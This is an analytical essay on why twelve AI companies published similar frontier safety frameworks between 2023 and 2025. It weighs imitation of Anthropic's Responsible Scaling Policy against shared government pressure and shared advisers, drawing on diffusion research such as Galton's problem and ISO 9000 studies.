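# Did AI companies copy each other's safety practices or respond to the same causes?

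## The spread of AI safety frameworks and three explanations for it

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of February 2025, twelve companies had a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number had more than doubled in 2025.

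The twelve companies all published the same general kind of document within seventeen months, although no law required it at the time and their businesses are quite different. Meta has given away the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training), Cohere sells language models to other firms, and Nvidia mostly sells the chips that other companies use to train models.

There are three possible explanations. The later companies may have imitated Anthropic. All the companies, including Anthropic, may have responded to the same governments and the same worries. Or a few advisers and employees may have carried one idea from company to company. How much difference Anthropic made by going first depends partly on which of these explanations is right, or on how they combine.

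### What a framework contains

Most frameworks work through conditional promises, known as if-then commitments. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. One way for a model to reach Level 3 is to succeed at half the tasks in an autonomy test. The tasks bear on whether the model could gather resources and keep copies of itself running without human help. Once a model reaches Level 3, Anthropic must have security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and it may not release the model until thorough adversarial testing finds no risk of catastrophe. If the security is not ready, Anthropic has promised to pause training.

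The next two frameworks follow the same logic but use different rules. OpenAI (2023) scored models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind (2024) defined "Critical Capability Levels" and said it would pause deployment or development if a model approached one before the safeguards were ready, though it kept the option of adding further protocols instead. Both companies tied their testing to growth in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in algorithms. OpenAI committed to retesting at every increase of more than twofold, while Google DeepMind aimed to retest at every sixfold increase.

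The fullest inventory of what the twelve frameworks have in common is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and that, under its earlier name ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its policy. It had previously listed nine elements shared by the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, and in March 2025 it looked for them in the other documents. In its December update, METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve frameworks and measures to protect model weights in eleven. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it.

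METR's method tends to find similarities, because it took its checklist from the earliest frameworks and did not ask what the later ones contain that the first three lack. Even so, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds by METR's count. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are quite different from the engineered pandemics and self-replicating models that worried Anthropic. The figure of twelve is also partly a judgement, since METR leaves out IBM and Samsung, which published documents in response to the same international commitments. An explanation of the spread therefore has to account for only a fairly loose resemblance, in which the frameworks share a basic structure but vary a good deal in content.

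### The order of events

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of the twelve frameworks and dates each. The table lists those dates alongside the main government actions and company announcements.

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make voluntary safety commitments |
| September 2023 (day not stated) | UK government | Asks leading AI companies to set out their safety policies |
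| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, then ARC Evals | General proposal for responsible scaling policies |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI | Announces a Preparedness team and a forthcoming policy on catastrophic risk |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies | Publish their replies to the UK request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
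| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Sixteen companies promise to publish a framework by the next summit, in France |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | AI Safety Framework |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework |
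| 9 February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | The deadline set in Seoul |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| 2 August 2025 | European Union | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
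| 1 January 2026 | California | A law requiring large developers to publish a framework takes effect |

Naver is a South Korean internet company, Magic is an American start-up that builds coding models, and G42 is a technology group from the United Arab Emirates.

### Imitation, convergent response and shared source

The three explanations are easiest to distinguish by asking what the other eleven companies would have done if Anthropic had written its policy in September 2023 but kept it private.

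Imitation means that a company adopts a practice because another company did, and would otherwise have adopted it later, differently or never. Evidence for one of these three possibilities is not evidence for the others. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI might have published the same framework in the summer of 2024. Google DeepMind might have published on the same day in May 2024, but with general principles instead of capability thresholds. Magic, a small company, might never have published a framework.

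In convergent response, companies adopt similar practices separately, each reacting to the same outside demand or the same problem. They would have adopted much the same practices even if the first framework had never been published. The outside demand, or common pressure, could come from governments, customers, investors or the public. A shared problem can lead to similar practices without any such pressure. A company that tests its models for help with bioweapons has to decide what result would be alarming and what it would do about it, so the decision to test leads almost automatically to thresholds and planned responses. Competent people working separately on the same task would be expected to produce frameworks that are alike at that general level.

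The third explanation is that a shared source, such as an adviser, employee, template or paper, brought the same idea to several companies. Here too, little would have changed if Anthropic had published nothing, because the other companies would still have got the idea from that source. The obvious candidate is ARC Evals, later renamed METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, says the group had been consulting with several parties on such policies. On this account, Anthropic was the first company to receive an idea that ARC Evals was already taking to others.

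The drawer changes little under either convergent response or a shared source, so distinguishing the two requires a different thought experiment. This one removes ARC Evals and similar organizations but leaves the White House, the British government and the dangerous capabilities unchanged. If convergent response is the right explanation, the companies would still have written similar frameworks. If they relied on a shared source, they might still have written something, but the results would have had much less in common.

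A company might read Anthropic's policy closely and borrow its structure when it was already about to publish a nearly identical document that same week. Under the definition above, this is not imitation, because the copying made no difference. That may seem odd, since the company did copy in the everyday sense, but it is the right result for anyone who wants to know what Anthropic's publication caused.

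### How the explanations combine

The same explanation need not apply to all twelve companies. OpenAI published its framework within three months of Anthropic, when no public commitment required it to. Cohere published on the second day of the Paris summit, after promising in Seoul to do so by then. One explanation probably doesn't fit both cases equally well.

Different explanations can also account for different parts of a single document. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set a deadline, which can explain why a company published in a particular month but explains less well why its document sorts risk into numbered levels. A company might have timed publication to meet the summit's deadline, taken the document's structure from a METR template and taken a particular threshold from a rival.

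The early frameworks contain evidence for more than one explanation. Anthropic described its commitments as being in the spirit of a framework that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and also of emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US. OpenAI presented its framework as another way to meet the commitments it had made in July 2023, and in the next sentence recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. Companies have reasons to credit others publicly, and neither passage shows what would have happened without these influences. Still, the passages make it hard to argue that only one influence was at work.

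The hardest combination to untangle is a chain, in which one cause works through another. In October 2023 the British government published a paper recommending "responsible capability scaling", under which companies would say in advance at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, several companies were already putting this into action. Perhaps officials recommended the practice partly because Anthropic had shown that a company would accept it. If so, Anthropic indirectly influenced any company that later published under government pressure, even one that never read Anthropic's policy. The chain could equally have started earlier, with METR, then called ARC Evals. Its September proposal cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, as an existing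 discussion of responsible scaling, so the phrase had reached ministers very early. In that case the officials and Anthropic may both have been drawing on ARC Evals, and the government's plans would have been almost the same if Anthropic had never published its policy.

### Why likeness does not settle the matter

The difficulty is much older than AI. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished social action, which takes account of other people, from behaviour that merely looks coordinated. In his example, many people on a street put up their umbrellas at once when a shower starts. Each does so to stay dry, not in response to the others.

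Weber could be confident because everyone can see the rain. A photograph that shows the open umbrellas but not the weather would fit three explanations. It may be raining, one cautious man may have opened his umbrella and led the others to assume he had felt a drop, or they may all have heard the same forecast. A sharper photograph would fit all three equally well.

This is a problem of identification, that is, of whether the available data could, even in principle, distinguish between causal explanations. It differs from the problem of having too few cases, because more cases help when relevant data are noisy but not when the rival explanations predict the same observations.

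Knowing when each company adopted a safety framework is somewhat more useful for identifying copying than knowing only which companies have one, because a company that copies has to come second. But a shared cause can also lead companies to adopt frameworks one after another, which looks the same as copying. The cause may reach some companies before others, and companies differ in how quickly they notice it and how long they take to respond.

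The publication dates of the first two frameworks exactly fit both copying and a response to the same cause. Anthropic published on 19 September 2023, 60 days after the White House commitments of 21 July, and OpenAI published 90 days after Anthropic. OpenAI may have read Anthropic's policy and taken 90 days to produce its own. Alternatively, both companies could have started work in July, with OpenAI needing 150 days because it was a larger organisation with more teams to consult. Dates from ten more companies would not show which explanation is right if each company might have its own unknown delay. An internal draft dated before 19 September would help, as would evidence from a company that faced the same pressure without having seen Anthropic's policy.

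Weber's street shows how we can see influence where there is none. The opposite mistake is to treat copies as separate discoveries, and the classic warning against it comes from a meeting of anthropologists in London. In a paper published in 1889, Edward Tylor compared the marriage customs of some 350 peoples to see which customs occurred together. He counted 45 societies in which a husband and his wife's family ceremonially avoid each other, and 65 in which the husband goes to live permanently with his wife's family. If the two customs were unrelated, we would expect eight or nine societies to have both. Tylor found fourteen and concluded that the customs had a real connection.

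Francis Galton, the statistician and president of the Anthropological Institute, raised an objection now called Galton's problem. Tylor's calculation treated each people as an independent case, but some of them might have taken their customs from a common source. If half of the fourteen were neighbours who had borrowed both customs together, Tylor had far fewer than fourteen independent pieces of evidence. The objection covers both imitation, where a people copies its neighbour, and a shared source, where two peoples inherit from the same ancestor.

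Statisticians can roughly estimate how much information is lost when cases are not independent. If *n* cases all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases. Twelve companies with a correlation of 0.1 would count as fewer than six independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.5 as fewer than two. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the correlation among AI companies' decisions on safety policy.

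Galton's problem matters when someone cites the twelve frameworks as proof that capability thresholds are a sound idea. If most of the companies took the idea from Anthropic or METR, their agreement amounts to one or two independent judgements and a number of decisions to follow them. Those decisions are still some evidence, since a company can decline to copy a bad idea, but they are weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be.

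The twelve companies are a poor sample for separating the explanations, because they were exposed to the possible causes together. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published its proposal a week later. All six companies that answered the British request in October 2023 are among the twelve, and all twelve signed the Seoul commitments, some of them after the summit. The most useful comparison may be with the companies that did not publish. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of these twenty as having published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six had made the same promise and could read the same documents, so for them, at least, a public commitment and a rival's example were not enough to bring about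 a published framework.

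## The case that rivals imitated the first adopter

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it announced the policy in September 2023, it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to have better safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the aim, describing good risk governance as "exportable".

In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of the policy and counted the race to the top among the plan's successes. It wrote that the policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", citing as evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It added that some companies had since built filters against bioweapons requests, as Anthropic had, and that the principles behind such policies had helped to inform laws in California,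 New York and the EU. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind almost eight, so "a few months" is about right for OpenAI but understates the time Google DeepMind took.

Two researchers outside the company, Williams and Freund, make a similar claim in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI. They write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they worry that other companies may lower their commitments if Anthropic now calls its own earlier ones unrealistic. They don't name the companies that followed Anthropic or give evidence that they did, so the claim is best read as the judgement of two specialists.

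Both statements are compatible with quite a small effect, such as OpenAI publishing a policy it had already planned a few months sooner.

### Why a company would copy a rival

Management research on why firms copy each other may help explain why a company would copy a restriction its competitor had volunteered for. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?*, sort the many explanations into two groups. In information-based theories, a firm follows others that it thinks know more than it does. In rivalry-based theories, it follows them to keep up with its competitors or to reduce competition.

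In 2023, no AI company knew whether its business would suffer if it announced the conditions under which it would stop training. Customers might have feared losing a product they relied on, and investors might have objected. Anthropic took that risk first, and its rivals could watch what happened before deciding whether to do the same.

But Anthropic's example could have taught rivals only that publishing a framework was manageable, not that complying with one was. The promises required fairly little of Anthropic until it had a model that might need Level 3 safeguards, which it first activated in May 2025. By the time Anthropic reported that it had done this with a reasonable burden on its operations, all twelve companies had published their frameworks.

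Information-based copying can also lead to more copying. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a framework is worth having, and that a well-informed rival is twice as likely to publish one if it is worth having as if it isn't. When one rival publishes, the company should raise its estimate to 67%. When a second rival publishes, the estimate should rise to 80% if that rival judged the matter independently, but stay at 67% if it merely copied the first. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, so a company may mistake one firm's judgement for the agreement of several and publish a framework too.

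Rivals are compared with each other, so once Anthropic had a policy, customers, recruits and officials could ask OpenAI why it had none. Each new framework made the companies without one stand out more. The press did compare the companies' policies. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces Preparedness Framework to track and mitigate AI risks* has a section contrasting OpenAI's framework with the policy of Anthropic, its "chief rival".

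Anthropic still counts on this kind of pressure. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of the policy's third version, explains the reasoning behind it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Roadmap of safety goals. Karnofsky expects that if other companies commit to similar documents and Anthropic's are good, outsiders will compare them and the other companies will feel pressure to make theirs good too. He adds that how much pressure they feel depends on how concerned people are about AI risks in general.

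Competition can also lead firms to adopt different practices. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou point out in *Competition or Imitation?* that one leading school of thought predicts that organizations will copy whatever seems legitimate, while another predicts that competitors will diverge because each does better where it has fewer rivals. An AI company could try to win customers by having fewer restrictions than Anthropic. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Rivalry therefore gives companies a reason to copy safety practices that are visible and easy to adopt, and a reason to take advantage of a competitor that adopts burdensome ones.

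Researchers have found it hard to separate these motives even in much simpler industries. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* examines new products in the Japanese soft-drink industry, where manufacturers duplicate each other's product lines much more than American manufacturers do. Its results support both kinds of theory.

Sociologists describe a further motive for imitation, the wish to look legitimate when nobody knows what works. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, distinguish three ways that organizations in the same field become alike, a process they call isomorphism. Organizations may yield to pressure from governments and others they depend on (coercive), hire people with the same professional training and contacts (normative), or copy organizations that seem successful or legitimate (mimetic). These correspond closely to common pressure, a shared source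 and imitation.

DiMaggio and Powell connect copying with unclear goals and poorly understood technology. AI companies faced both in 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes its own risk thresholds as "speculative" and the study of catastrophic AI risk as far behind where it needs to be. A company in that position can't be sure which tests will work, but it can see what a respected competitor has published and more easily defend a similar document to its board or a minister. If this is the motive, we would expect the company to copy the parts that outsiders notice and take less care over the parts that would be burdensome to follow.

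### What OpenAI wrote about Anthropic's approach

The best direct evidence of imitation is in OpenAI's December 2023 framework, where OpenAI credited other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. OpenAI therefore knew about these policies before it published its own, and approved of them.

OpenAI linked the words "Responsible Scaling Policies" to ARC Evals' general proposal and did not name Anthropic, although Anthropic was the only company that had published such a policy. OpenAI may have preferred to credit a nonprofit over a competitor, or it may have taken the idea from ARC Evals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to the ARC Evals outline. Since ARC Evals had also helped Anthropic write its policy, the similarity doesn't show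 which of the two OpenAI was following, if either.

An earlier statement, which OpenAI (2023) wrote for the British government's AI summit, is more revealing. It described OpenAI's forthcoming framework on 26 October 2023, 37 days after Anthropic published its policy. In a note, OpenAI explained that it would not call the framework a Responsible Scaling Policy because a model's abilities can grow dramatically without much growth in scale, for instance through better algorithms. This reason was fairly weak, because Anthropic already scheduled its tests by effective compute, not by scale alone. Still, OpenAI expected readers to compare its framework with Responsible Scaling Policies and wanted a different name for its own.

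The same statement contains evidence that OpenAI was already moving in this direction. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. OpenAI wrote that the board had some of the features people discuss in connection with responsible scaling policies, such as an emphasis on adversarial testing. The board had reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy.

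The board dealt only with releases, however, and had no say over whether to train a model. OpenAI's December framework also limits development. If Anthropic's example changed the content of OpenAI's policy, the limit on development is a likely result. OpenAI has not said where that limit came from.

### Anthropic's promise to match its competitors

Anthropic has since written a rule for imitating its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. One of them, "General upleveling", applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent does. If Anthropic could achieve the same at similar or lower cost, it promises "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but it does not promise to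 delay training or release in the meantime.

Anthropic makes a stricter commitment for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match those competitors' overall level of safety and delay its own models until it has done so.

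Under both rules, Anthropic says it would act because of what a competitor did, which is what imitation means. The conditions also fit the theories of copying quite well, because Anthropic has to be able to see what the competitor did and have the means to do the same. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. Williams and Freund welcome the upleveling promise as support for a race to the top and encourage other companies to make similar promises.

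Anthropic had earlier allowed itself to lower its safeguards in response to competitors. Williams and Freund explain that, under the second version of its policy, it could do so if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

These clauses show that at least one leading company treats its rivals' safety practices as a reason to change its own. They are weak evidence about how the twelve frameworks came about, because Anthropic made the upleveling promise a year after the last of them appeared, and the promise binds only Anthropic, the first adopter.

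### Following Anthropic and being caused to follow it

The main objection is that Anthropic's only evidence is the order of events. Similar frameworks appeared soon after its own, but a shared cause would explain the dates equally well. To show that it encouraged the other companies, Anthropic would need a reason to think they would otherwise have acted later or differently, and its assessment doesn't include one.

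OpenAI gives a different account in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), which presents the framework as part of its progress on commitments made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and the Seoul summit in May 2024. But OpenAI had published the framework five months before Seoul, so the Seoul commitments can't have caused it. The company was reporting existing work to an audience of governments. A company's later account of why a policy was adopted is poor evidence of the reasons at the time, and this includes Anthropic's account of its rivals.

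Anthropic also has an interest in the claim that rivals imitated it. It builds systems that it believes could be catastrophic, and it justifies this partly by arguing that a responsible company at the front of the field can improve how the whole field behaves. It lists "example-setting" among the ways it hopes to advance its recommendations for the industry. Its justification would be weaker if no rival had followed its example.

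Anthropic reported failures as well as this success, admitting that its capability thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks and that government action on AI safety had been slow. These admissions make its assessment somewhat more believable, though they also helped Anthropic explain why it was dropping its commitment to pause.

OpenAI, by contrast, had little to gain from telling the public that it had taken a safety policy from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers. Its brief acknowledgement may therefore understate Anthropic's influence. OpenAI very probably took Anthropic's policy into account when it prepared its own, but nothing it has published shows how different its framework would have been without Anthropic's policy, or how much later it would have appeared.

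### What we should see if companies imitated Anthropic

If imitation explains the spread, each new framework should have made the remaining companies more likely to publish soon afterwards, even after accounting for summits and other outside events. The order in which companies published should depend on why they imitated. Direct competitors of Anthropic, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, should have moved quickly if they wanted to keep level with it. Companies that wanted to learn from other frameworks had more reason to wait until several had been published, particularly if they had little safety expertise.

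Similarities between a rival's policy and Anthropic's would suggest copying if the problem itself didn't require them, as with the same number of risk levels, the same testing interval or the same turn of phrase. The companies could also have taken such details from a common template. Different wording is only weak evidence against imitation, because a company that copies a rival may well want to hide it, or at least to have its own name for the result.

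Anthropic's later revisions offer another test, because companies that still imitate it should adopt those changes too. Karnofsky hopes that others will adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps, while Williams and Freund fear that they will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, which would require less of the companies. If neither happens, imitation could still explain the original frameworks, since a company can copy a rival's policy and later revise it for its own reasons.

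## The case that companies answered the same pressure

Governments asked leading AI companies for safety commitments three times between July 2023 and May 2024, and each time they approached several companies at once. The third time, in Seoul, they also got the companies to accept a deadline of February 2025. A company that published its first framework that month therefore had a good reason to do so whether or not it had read Anthropic's policy. But the three requests covered different things, and the first did not include anything like a safety framework.

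### What governments asked for

The White House commitments of July 2023 left out responsible capability scaling, the idea at the centre of most frameworks. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas of good practice and identifies six that many leading companies had already promised to work on in July. The six include testing models, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated material, but not responsible capability scaling. A company could have kept all its July promises without saying which test result would make it stop.

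In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked companies to describe their safety policies. The government's list of nine areas begins with responsible capability scaling. According to the UK Government, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published replies on 27 October. Officials released their own guidance the same day, and it comes close to describing a safety framework. It recommends that companies set risk thresholds precise enough for different observers to agree on whether a model has crossed one, attach specific safeguards to each threshold, and prepare to pause training or restrict access if the safeguards are not ready.

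The request probably affected what OpenAI said and when. OpenAI's reply opens with its forthcoming Preparedness Framework, just as the government's list opens with responsible capability scaling. Officials had publicly asked how OpenAI would manage more capable models. OpenAI answered, a week before an international summit, that a policy was coming, so failing to publish one would have been embarrassing.

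Other companies answered the same request without writing a framework. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* explains that the company organised its detailed reply around the nine areas, and reports a larger team for adversarial testing, changes to its security process and new research grants. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all replied in October 2023, but none of them published a framework until February 2025. The government had called its guidance a "potential menu" and said it was not mandating any combination of policies, so a company could satisfy the request by describing what it already did. Five of the six companies had no framework when Donelan wrote or soon afterwards, and only two of those, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, produced one within a year.

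The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were much more specific. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model. It also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Ten of the twelve companies that now have frameworks were among the original sixteen signatories, and seven of those ten had no framework when they signed. Naver published one the following month. The other six published theirs in the nine days ending on the last day of the Paris summit.

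If those six companies were only imitating Anthropic, it is hard to see why they waited more than sixteen months and then all published at once. The deadline seems to have mattered even to Google DeepMind, which had already met it but updated its framework on 4 February, a week before the summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025).

The text of the Seoul commitments can also explain why the frameworks differ so much. A definition at the end of the UK Government's text allows companies to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia could therefore publish frameworks without capability thresholds and still claim to have kept their promise.

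The quality of the documents fits this picture. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria are demanding, but a company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. Companies should have come nearer to that if they were studying their rivals closely and copying what worked, but had no reason to if they mainly needed to publish something by a certain date.

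There are two reasons not to give the Seoul commitments too much credit for companies' frameworks. Six signatories never published one, and Magic published one in July 2024 although it was not among the original sixteen signatories. The UK Government added more companies to its public list in February 2025, so unless Magic had agreed privately before then, it wrote its framework without having made the commitments.

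### Documents written for the law

Legal duties arrived too late to cause the first twelve frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish a framework as an example of a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework.

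Companies might have acted because they expected such laws. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it. A company that feared such a bill could have published a voluntary framework to argue that regulation was unnecessary, or to influence what the regulation would require. This is plausible for frameworks written in 2024, but it would better explain why companies wanted to look responsible in general than why they published a framework on a particular date or chose a particular design.

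The laws are more useful as an undisputed example of companies responding to common pressure. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out such a plan. OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, written for both the Californian law and the EU's Code. The two frameworks cover many of the same risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's also covers harmful manipulation.

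As in 2023, Anthropic published first, OpenAI followed a few months later, and the documents resemble each other. This time, however, both companies named the legal requirements they were responding to, and OpenAI would have had to explain its compliance even if Anthropic had published nothing. Anthropic's example may have influenced the details, but we would expect the resemblance and the order of publication even without that influence.

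Both companies kept their older, voluntary policies alongside the new documents. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy will continue to reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The legal documents therefore show fairly clearly what the companies published because they had to, but not why they had written voluntary policies two years earlier.

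Anthropic argues that SB 53 turns practices that responsible companies already follow into commitments they can't quietly abandon. If that is right, shared legal pressure may now be keeping safety frameworks in place, whatever first led companies to adopt them. A framework's survival after 2025 would then be poor evidence that the company would have chosen it freely.

### Customers, investors and insurers

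Like governments, businesses that buy AI services are a possible source of common pressure, because they make demands of their suppliers. OpenAI's reply to the British government gives some idea of what these customers look for. OpenAI reported that it undergoes SOC 2 Type 2 audits, in which outside auditors check whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. It also runs an online portal where customers can examine its controls and audit reports.

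These demands concern data protection rather than catastrophic risk. A bank that uses a chatbot would suffer directly if the supplier leaked its records. If the same model helped someone start a pandemic, nearly all the harm would fall on other people, so the bank has little reason to pay more for a supplier that has promised to guard against that.

The order in which companies published also suggests that customers mattered little. If business customers had been demanding safety frameworks, we would expect Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere to have published early, because they sell heavily to businesses. But all three published only in the week of the Paris summit or just before it. Customers may have had more influence on content. Cohere's framework covers insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are failures a corporate buyer would worry about.

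Investors and insurers have more reason to care about rare disasters, since a single one could destroy a company or produce enormous claims. Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use assessments of frameworks to judge their exposure to AI risks, and that businesses building on a model could use them to understand the liability they might inherit. But these suggestions are not evidence that any investor or insurer ever made a framework a condition of funding or coverage.

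Customer pressure has spread other management practices. The best-known case is ISO 9000, a family of international standards for how a firm controls the quality of its work. Certification is voluntary and cost a firm $187,000 on average in the 1990s, but the number of certificates worldwide rose from about 47,000 in September 1993 to about 272,000 in December 1998.

In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002), Guler, Guillén and Macpherson used data from 85 countries to try to separate the reasons for this growth. Governments and multinationals often required or preferred certified suppliers, so the researchers measured the demands of large buyers by government spending and foreign multinationals' investment, each relative to the size of the economy.

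They then built two measures of influence from abroad. For trading partners, they took the previous year's certificates in every other country and weighted them by the square of that country's share of trade:

Influence of trading partners on country *i* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (certificates in *j*) × (*j*'s share of *i*'s trade)²

For competitors, they weighted the certificates by how similar the two countries' mixes of exports and imports were, whether or not the countries traded with each other. Firms in Thailand and Turkey that sell similar goods have reason to watch each other even if they never do business together.

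The full model includes all the influences at once, along with each country's size, wealth and fixed characteristics. Its coefficients translate roughly into the following effects.

| Influence | More certificates after a 10% rise in the measure |
|---|---|
| Government spending | 4.5% |
| Foreign multinationals | 3.6% |
| Certificates among trading partners | 7.1% |
| Certificates among competitors | 1.4% |
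| Local technical knowledge | No clear effect |

Buyers' demands and imitation of competitors both seem to have mattered, though competitors had the smallest measured effect of the four that were clear. The largest effect, from trading partners, is the hardest to interpret. A firm whose foreign customers are certified may seek a certificate because those customers insist on it, because the firm learns from them, or because it comes to see certification as normal. Guler and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may capture several of these mechanisms together. The effects of government spending and competitors were no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a simpler method, which they considered unsuitable for this kind of data.

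The study is limited as evidence about AI companies for two reasons. It begins six years after the first certificates, so it explains how an established practice spread but provides little evidence about the early adopters. It also depends on large differences between countries in how many multinationals they hosted and whom they traded with. The leading AI companies dealt with mostly the same governments at the same time, so there is much less variation to learn from.

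A practice can also spread from its first adopters through the pressure they put on other companies. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* examines the view that European firms were the first to seek certificates in large numbers and then required their suppliers abroad to get them too. Such a supplier is responding to customer pressure, but the pressure comes from a firm that adopted the practice earlier.

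### The safeguards against biological weapons in 2025

In 2025, three companies introduced similar safeguards as their models approached similar levels of skill in biology. This is the best example of companies acting alike because of a shared problem rather than outside pressure.

Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology under its Preparedness Framework and added its own system for monitoring and blocking dangerous answers. At the start of August, about ten weeks after Anthropic's release, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional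 safeguards because tests had put the model at an early-warning level for this kind of risk.

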